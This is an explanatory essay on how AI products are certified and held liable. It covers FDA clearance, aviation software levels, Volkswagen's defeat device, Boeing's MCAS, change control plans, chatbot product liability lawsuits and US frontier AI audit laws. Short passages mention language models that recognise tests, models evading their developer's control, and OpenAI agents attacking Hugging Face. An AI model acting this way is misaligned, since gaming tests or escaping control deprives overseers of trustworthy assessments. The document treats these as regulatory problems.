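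Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that 159 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 took this route. Those devices relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which contained no AI. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of sick people the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

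Generative AI fits this system less well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device as of April 2026. If the pharmacy assistant counted as a device in the United States, it might be among the first to be authorised.

### Cars

In Europe, a national authority approves each type of car before sale, based largely on a technical service's tests of sample vehicles. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, but they need an emissions certificate before sale.

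Sample tests cover too few situations for a car that drives itself. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles therefore require the approval authority to audit the maker's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, controls changes and monitors its cars on the road. The authority also examines the maker's safety argument and runs its own tests.

The AI Act adds little to this because none of its assessment procedures currently applies to AI in vehicles (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). The detailed methods come from industry standards. Locherer and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires a structured safety argument like the pharmacy's safety case.

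### Aircraft

Aviation authorities decide how carefully a company must develop software based on what would happen if the software failed. The table shows the levels in DO-178C, the standard most makers of airborne software follow, with the failure rates authorities accept for large aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Accepted rate per flight hour | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
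|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No binding figure | 26 | No set share of the code |

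Suppose the pharmacy's order service sends an order only if the customer has confirmed it, the prescription is in force and 21 days have passed since the last box. The three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, but Level A testing needs only the one where all three hold and the three where exactly one fails. The authority reviews the plans and samples the results as the work proceeds, not only once the product is finished.

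Assessors can learn almost nothing about a trained network from code coverage, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. The program that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition, so one input can exercise nearly every line. Aviation authorities are still working out what to use instead. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from AI that keeps learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, also starting with systems that do not learn in flight. According to Locherer and colleagues, assessors of AI in machinery also lack an accepted, systematic method like the ones they use for conventional software.

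### A car that recognised the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that about 482,000 Volkswagen diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. All had passed the official test. Their software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car on a test bench follows a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays still, and when the software recognised this pattern, it turned the emissions controls fully on. Volkswagen later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

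The Volkswagens would have passed the official test however many times it was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between test and road emissions by measuring the cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another 5 to 20 times.

For approval, American rules required carmakers to disclose any design feature that changes the emissions controls under particular conditions, but Volkswagen left this one out. Regulators had no independent access to the software. Volkswagen admitted to the feature only after the EPA and California refused to certify its 2016 models until it explained the road test results.

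An inspector with access to the engine's code could have found the defeat device. Contag and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), automatically searched 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400. A language model that recognises tests has no equivalent piece of code to search for, so inspectors would depend much more on varying the test conditions.

### A wrong hazard assessment

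Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and the pilots could not keep control.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked this assessment in a simulator, but only by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls. Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault, which also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about speed and altitude. Pilots in the accidents had to work out what was happening amid these alerts.

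The table allows a major failure to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so correctly classifying the failure as catastrophic would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

The FAA also lacked full information about MCAS. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international review led by a former safety board chairman found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted, and that separate FAA groups received information about it in fragments. A congressional committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged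 the result catastrophic. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

The review therefore failed partly because of concealment, but an honest company can also make a wrong assumption about people. The pharmacy chain's limit on wrong doses depends on the assumption that one in 50 customers who read a wrong dose would act on it. An assessor who checked only the arithmetic would miss an error in that figure, so the chain should test it on customers. Similarly, a simulator session with ordinary airline pilots and a faulty sensor would probably have exposed Boeing's error.

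### Which changes need a new approval

MCAS was a change to an aircraft family that the FAA first approved in 1967. AI products change far more often, so the law has to specify which changes need a new review.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers of systems that continue to learn can avoid a new assessment by defining the changes in advance in their technical documentation, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed these definitions must be. A provider that assesses its own compliance could therefore give itself very broad permission to make changes.

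Medical devices must also satisfy European device law, which has its own test for significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. A proposed reform would add change plans to device law.

Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission. A competitor who wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one. Otherwise, the FDA could over time end up basing approvals on versions it had never seen.

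FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the three parts of a plan. The maker describes the planned changes, specifies how it will develop and check them, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The plans are optional, and changes must stay within the device's intended use. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials advised including only a few specific changes that the maker can verify.

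One example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its change plan allows retraining for speed, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new submission. Using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug requires a new submission, because the plan did not include that change.

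### One update of the pharmacy assistant

Suppose the chain sells its assistant in the United States as a medical device. Customers often misspell medicine names, so the model matches what they type to a short list of photographs of medicine boxes, and the customer picks the right one. The chain wants to retrain the model on new misspellings every few months.

| Part of the plan | The chain's entry |
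|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the approved model on misspelled names; adjust how sure it must be before it shows a list. The users, purpose, tools and dose database stay the same |
| Data | Pharmacists label names that customers typed; engineers never see the test names |
| Tests | The right box appears at least as often as before, within half a percentage point; no more lists than before that omit the right box but show a lookalike; no missed handover in 300 crisis scripts |
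| Release | One customer in 20 gets the update for the first week; the old version stays ready; the app tells customers what changed |
| Benefits and risks | Fewer customers give up; more might choose a similar box with a different strength |

The team runs the approved model and the retrained one on the same 10,000 names. The right box appears for 94% of names with the old model and 96% with the new one. The new model corrects 300 of the old one's mistakes and makes 100 new ones. When both models face the same n names, the standard error of the difference is

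√(300 + 100 − (300 − 100)²/n) / n ≈ 0.2 percentage points,

so the improvement is probably between 1.6 and 2.4 points. The update easily passes the first test.

The update fails the second test. The old model produced five lists that included a lookalike but not the right box, and the new one produced 12. With 200,000 conversations about doses each month, that would mean 240 such lists a month instead of 100. If one customer in 25 picks the lookalike, wrong doses would rise from four a month to nearly ten, above the chain's limit of about eight. The difference could be due to chance, but the plan requires evidence that the update is no worse than the old model.

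The engineers make the other change the plan allows, so that the model prompts for the name again when its confidence is low. On 10,000 new names, the right box appears 95% of the time, with four lookalike lists. The crisis scripts also pass, so the chain can release the update and file the results.

The names have to be fresh because each repeated attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If a test passes 5% of updates that are just bad enough to reject, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A product that changes weekly reaches 20 attempts in less than five months. The plan should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

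Adding advice on children's doses would need a new submission, and so would changing the base model. If the chain only rents access to the model, the supplier might replace it without asking, so the contract has to guarantee a fixed version for the chain to keep to its plan.

Ordinary code can grade these lists because the right box is known. An update to how the assistant talks would be harder to check, because the chain would probably want another language model to grade the replies. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating a model used this way. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a model has selected.

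### A real update, and how few companies plan one

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from scans, has been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the approved version with an update on the same 300 patients. Several of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. The update uses age, sex and lung capacity as well as scans. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, though both gains could be due to chance. The old model still handles patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

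The update had to meet the same minimums as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and neither figure could fall by more than ten percentage points. That margin is loose for sensitivity, since a fall from 41% to 31% would mean finding about a quarter fewer patients. If the margin were the only test, and each version were compared only with the one before it, two such updates could halve sensitivity. The fixed minimums guard against this, as does comparing the update with the originally approved version, which the researchers did.

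*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) builds both safeguards into a system for deciding on updates. In a demonstration on predicting sepsis, the system was set to reject any update that detected less than 65% of cases. A retrained model detected 70.2%, but this was too far below the original 72.3%, so the system sent the update to clinicians for review. The researchers call their thresholds illustrative, and they engineered most of the failures in this demonstration.

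Few companies use change plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives 10.2% for 2025 and credits the figure to the consultancy Innolitics. Innolitics' *March 2026* (2026) reports plans for two of 24 devices. The sources may define AI devices differently, so the apparent decline may not be real. The counts also don't measure how many updates companies made under their plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a study of 2023 to 2025 that describes the low use as a "missed opportunity".

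### Frozen designs and unreviewed updates

Critics of certification argue that it keeps old designs on the market and delays safety fixes. Almarie and colleagues put the median 510(k) review at 151 days, long enough for a product that changes weekly to fall 21 versions behind. If a fault caused 100 wrong doses a month, customers would read roughly 500 of them during the review.

The 737 MAX case partly supports the critics. Boeing had a strong incentive to modify an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, because airlines wanted to avoid new simulator training for their pilots. The MCAS software was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessor despite having larger engines. Boeing began working on a software fix after the first crash but had not finished it when the second aircraft crashed 19 weeks later.

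The opposing argument is that an unreviewed update invalidates the evidence behind the approval. This is particularly true of a trained model, since retraining can change any part of its behaviour. Companies can also misuse updates. The US Justice Department found that in 2014 Volkswagen presented new software as an improvement while using it to make its cars better at recognising tests.

The second argument is stronger when a company retrains a model, and the first is stronger when it repairs ordinary code. If the pharmacy fixes the duplicate order, an engineer can read the change and see that it does not alter the dose database. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes allows many such repairs without a new submission, provided they only restore the behaviour the agency cleared. A company that keeps the model separate from the rest of the product therefore has less to re-examine after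 each change.

Change plans help less with emergencies, because a maker can plan only for changes it foresees. Regulators may not learn of a slow decline in accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's adverse event database cannot record such a decline, which does not count as a reportable event. Their system therefore raises an alarm about the version in use separately from its decision on the new one, so a company learns that customers are at risk even when no replacement is ready.

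A company can then withdraw the faulty function or go back to an earlier approved version without waiting for a new design. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and took 20 months to approve its return.

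## Liability for unsafe design, and audit laws for frontier developers

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product. If the product then hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether the design was defective. A design defect is a fault in how the company conceived the product, so every copy has it. The European Union and most American states apply strict liability, which means the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

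### Expectations and alternative designs

California's courts use two tests for a design defect, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A pharmacy customer who taps once and receives two boxes of blood thinner has a strong case, because an ordinary user would expect one tap to order one box.

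A wrong answer is harder to judge this way. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes, though they probably expect better from an app with a pharmacy's name on it. The test also protects people less as their expectations fall, so a market full of unreliable chatbots could make each chatbot easier to defend in court.

Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the product with a reasonable alternative design. Roughly, leaving out a safety measure is a defect if

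B < N × L,

where B is the yearly cost of the measure, N is the number of injuries it would prevent in a year, and L is the average loss from an injury. The cost includes any usefulness that the product would lose.

Suppose the pharmacy's model writes every dose itself and gets one in 1,000 wrong. With 200,000 conversations about doses a month, customers read 2,400 wrong doses a year. The chain assumes that one wrong dose in 1,000 causes a serious injury, which gives 2.4 serious injuries a year. The table is based on a value of €1 million per serious injury and an assumed cost of €400,000 a year to run a leaflet database.

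| Alternative design | Yearly cost | Serious injuries prevented a year | Value of the harm prevented | Is leaving it out a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the dose from the leaflet for the 70% of questions it answers | €400,000 | 1.68 | €1.68 million | Probably |
| Have pharmacists check the other 30% | €975,000 | At most 0.72 | At most €720,000 | Probably not |
| Refuse to answer the other 30% | Very little | None; about 35 more occur | Negative | No |

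The database costs less than a quarter of the harm it prevents, so a customer it would have protected should win. A customer hurt by an answer to a question the leaflets don't cover would probably lose under this test, but might still win under the consumer expectations test.

If the product refuses to answer, some customers will guess their dose, and on the earlier figures three of them a month would suffer a serious injury. A court can count these injuries when it considers refusal as an alternative design. Under the 1998 Restatement of product liability law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, an alternative design is not good enough if it adds dangers as great as those it removes.

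The pharmacists' row depends on the assumption that one in 50 customers acts on a wrong dose. If one in five does, the check prevents up to 7.2 injuries a year and is easily worth its cost. Lawyers on both sides would therefore argue about the share of customers who act on a wrong dose, and a chain that had measured it among customers would have evidence to show the court.

The burden of proof also varies by state. In many states, the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once that person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That is hard without a record of the alternatives the company considered.

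### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Neither test applies unless the thing that caused the harm is a product. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals case from 1991, shows why this requirement is a problem in cases about chatbots. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so strict liability did not apply. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product.

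Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with a character on Character.AI, Character Technologies' companion app. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies responded that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

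On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not from the ideas expressed in it. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. As The Dispatch explains, a judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiff could win if all her allegations were true. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

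Nobody will prove the claim in this lawsuit unless the parties reopen the case. Conway declined in July 2025 to certify the ruling for an early appeal, and Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view, which other judges may follow or ignore.

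Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that courts should ignore the line between the app and its ideas. He considers it illusory because nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design choices are expression that the US Constitution protects, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the government could not order them. That last argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though it did not decide the question for chatbots.

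Goldman is right that the line is blurred, but some cases are clear. The pharmacy's duplicate order is a defect in the app, whatever the assistant said. A wrong dose that the model writes in chat looks more like the mushroom book. The customer's lawyer would try to present it as an app defect by basing the claim on the missing leaflet check instead of the sentence itself, and on Conway's reasoning that might well work.

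Goldman also worries that any company supplying a model could become strictly liable for whatever others build with it, and might stop supplying models. The ruling is slightly narrower than that, since Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A supplier that only rents out a model would have a better defence.

### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, a California court brought twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties together in San Francisco, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, including those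 of two teenagers, among the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion. The court found that the cases share enough questions to proceed together. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by lawyers who defend companies, notes that coordination does not address the merits.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states' main charge, under consumer protection law, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They could win on that charge without any court finding the design defective. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit from Texas.

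The complaint closest to the pharmacy's business came in late October. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges in another suit that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

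| Case | What a court has decided | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The claims could proceed, and the app could count as a product | Whether the app was defective or caused the death; the parties settled |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | The California cases go to one court | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether it is defective |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A federal wrongful death case can continue alongside the state ones | The same questions |
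| State attorneys general | Nothing on the merits | Whether OpenAI misled the public |
| The epilepsy case | Nothing on the merits | What ChatGPT wrote, and whether it caused the death |

The judge in *Lyons* refused to pause or dismiss the case against OpenAI because he had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was not a loss for OpenAI on the substance.

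Plaintiffs may find it harder to prove causation than to show that a chatbot is a product. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Doctors can often identify the harm done by a wrong dose of medicine. A chatbot's effect on a person in crisis is harder to isolate because that person usually has other troubles too, and lawyers will dispute how much the chatbot added.

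Courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible for a chatbot's words under other areas of law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. In an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised. Although neither case was about defective products, both suggest that telling customers to check the answer will be a poor defence.

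### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier products.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The pharmacy's lawyers could keep the assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk class by narrowing its stated purpose, but its use for children's doses would still be foreseeable.

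The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if any of these conditions holds:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable or ordinary use.

A court must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter a lot for language models, since nobody can trace one wrong answer to a fault in the weights. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

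At first, breaches of the AI Act will rarely trigger the presumption for broken safety rules. The Act's duties for an assistant that counts as a medical device start only in August 2028, so a customer hurt in 2027 could not rely on a breach of them. Medical device law already applies, and a breach of its safety requirements would trigger the presumption.

The chain is liable as the manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own name. The model's supplier can be liable too if the model was defective and made the assistant defective, unless the fault lay in how the chain designed the rest of the assistant. A customer can then claim the full amount from either company. Terms and conditions cannot remove this liability, so a "use at your own risk" notice has no effect on the claim.

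A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Freezing the approved version therefore does not protect the chain once it learns that a leaflet has changed. The Directive's text does not apply this limit to the separate defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although Product Law Perspective does. That defence remains available for software unless a member state removes it.

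The mushroom problem also arises under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to its recitals, information is not a product. The EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old law in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes, and a reader was hurt. The pharmacy might compare its assistant's wrong dose to the newspaper's advice. The customer would reply that the assistant is software whose function is to find the right dose, and that it malfunctioned. The customer has the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new law.

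### What compliance protects against

A manufacturer that follows every mandatory rule avoids the presumption of defect that a breach would create, and has good evidence that it took safety seriously, but it can still lose. Under the Directive, compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect, as when a law prescribes a part that turns out to be dangerous. The AI Act leaves most design choices to the provider, so this defence will rarely apply. If the assistant meets the chain's own limit of one wrong dose in 24,000 and a customer is still injured, a court can find the assistant defective despite its CE mark.

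American courts generally treat compliance the same way, as evidence and not as a complete defence. Medical devices are a partial exception. In 2008, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that full FDA approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's design. In 1996, it had refused that protection to devices cleared as equivalent to an older one, because the FDA had reviewed their safety in less depth. Nearly all AI devices are cleared this way, so clearance will probably give most of their makers little protection against such lawsuits.

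This arrangement seems sensible. A thorough outside review of the design gives a court some reason to defer, and much more reason than a file the provider wrote and approved itself.

### Proposals in Britain and New Jersey

British product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical medium. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed extending the law to software and AI systems, however they are delivered. *Product liability*, its consultation paper, also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, a way of sharing risk where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, and a new framework for psychiatric harm. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its recommendations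 late in 2027.

In November, UK parliamentarians called for safety tests for chatbots. Compulsory tests could find common faults before anyone is hurt, and liability lawsuits can deal with the rare faults that the tests miss.

New Jersey's bill A5607 goes further than the British proposals. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". They could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care in the design. The bill covers companion, general-purpose and customer service chatbots, and a business that only distributes a chatbot could also be liable. A committee approved the bill by five votes to one, with one abstention, on 19 October, and in mid-November it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Another New Jersey bill,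 A5090, would fine generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harms, unless they had made reasonable efforts.

Supporters of strict liability argue that the company knows far more about the product than the customer does and can spread the cost of injuries across all its users. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, adds that a company that replaces a doctor or a writer with an AI should be liable for the AI's mistakes if it would be liable for the same mistakes by a human employee.

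The best objection is that a company pays for the injuries it causes but gets no credit for those it prevents. Suppose the pharmacy chain has built its leaflet database, and the model still answers the 60,000 questions a month that the leaflets don't cover. Those answers lead to 0.72 serious injuries a year. Under a duty never to cause injury, the chain pays about €720,000 for them. If the model stops answering, the chain pays nothing, but serious injuries among customers who guess rise to 36 a year. Under the risk-utility test, the chain could defend the answers by showing that more customers would be seriously injured without them.

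The objection is weaker if the chain can recover the money. The chain gives 720,000 such answers a year, so the liability comes to €1 per answer, which a pharmacy could perhaps absorb or charge for. The provider of a free chatbot with no other income would find that harder. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to keep improving safety after it has adopted every measure that a court would call reasonable, because inventing a cheaper check would still save it money.

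Requiring a defect for liability, as the Directive does, seems the better compromise for now. New Jersey's wording, taken literally, could make a provider pay for an injury that no feasible design would have prevented.

### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Lawsuits come too late for a disaster that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible. Three states have therefore placed duties on the largest developers in advance.

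California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. This doesn't cover wrong doses at a pharmacy, because the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

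New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

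| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Does it reach design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; the developer must describe its safeguards but chooses them itself |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes | Only afterwards, if the report leads to a change |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | It can, if the framework contains design commitments |

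None of these duties prescribes a design. New York came closest with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard is similar to a design defect test. The governor's later amendments removed the ban.

Auditors, like embedded assessors, need specific claims to check. They can search the training data for biology papers that the developer promised in its framework to remove, but they can hardly check a promise of "appropriate safeguards". A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to write vaguely, and the laws do little to stop it. Still, compulsory audits are better than voluntary access, because a developer cannot end them when it dislikes the findings.

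### Whether lawsuits discourage honest records

The pharmacy's hazard log might contain the entry "Pharmacist check rejected: €975,000 a year to prevent 0.7 serious injuries." Both an assessor and the lawyer for the next person injured would want to read that entry.

Engineers have reason to worry about such sentences. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank. The evidence suggested that managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and had weighed the cost of a repair against people's lives. The economist Kip Viscusi later showed several hundred jury-eligible people descriptions of companies that had declined to make a safety improvement. They tended to punish a company more if it had analysed the costs and risks first, although regulators routinely do such analyses.

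Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have already used companies' own safety concerns and disclosures against them. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted the allegation that Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 about users reading too much meaning into a model's text as support for a plausible inference that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman notes that at that stage she could not consider anything the companies had done since to address the concern. In the October complaints, the attorneys general cite OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A company lawyer who reads those complaints could easily advise the company to disclose less in the future.

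Other rules encourage companies to keep records. In California, a company has to prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks. In Europe, a product is presumed defective if the company withholds evidence. This presumption does not by itself penalize a company for keeping few records, because a company cannot disclose records it never made. But where safety law requires documentation or logs, failing to keep them can be a breach that leads to the same presumption.

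Strict liability may make companies slightly more candid. Under negligence law, a company benefits from not having known about a danger, but ignorance helps it much less when the only question is whether the product was defective. The Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the manufacturer's own staff noticed. Punitive damages still depend on what managers knew, which is probably why American companies are more nervous.

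There is some evidence that openness leads to fewer legal claims than lawyers fear. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims at the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits after the hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. However, the study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. Telling a patient about an error is also different from recording a decision to accept a risk.

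Nobody seems to have measured whether lawsuits lead AI developers to write less down. The effect probably differs by type of record. Liability gives companies a reason to document tests they passed and alternatives they considered, but also a reason to keep doubts out of writing or send them through lawyers so that they stay confidential. Those doubts are often the most useful part of a safety case.

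Aviation law offers a partial remedy. It bars the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can publish their conclusions without deciding who pays. The underlying facts remain available to both sides. SB 53 offers less protection. It exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not clearly from a plaintiff who asks a court for them.
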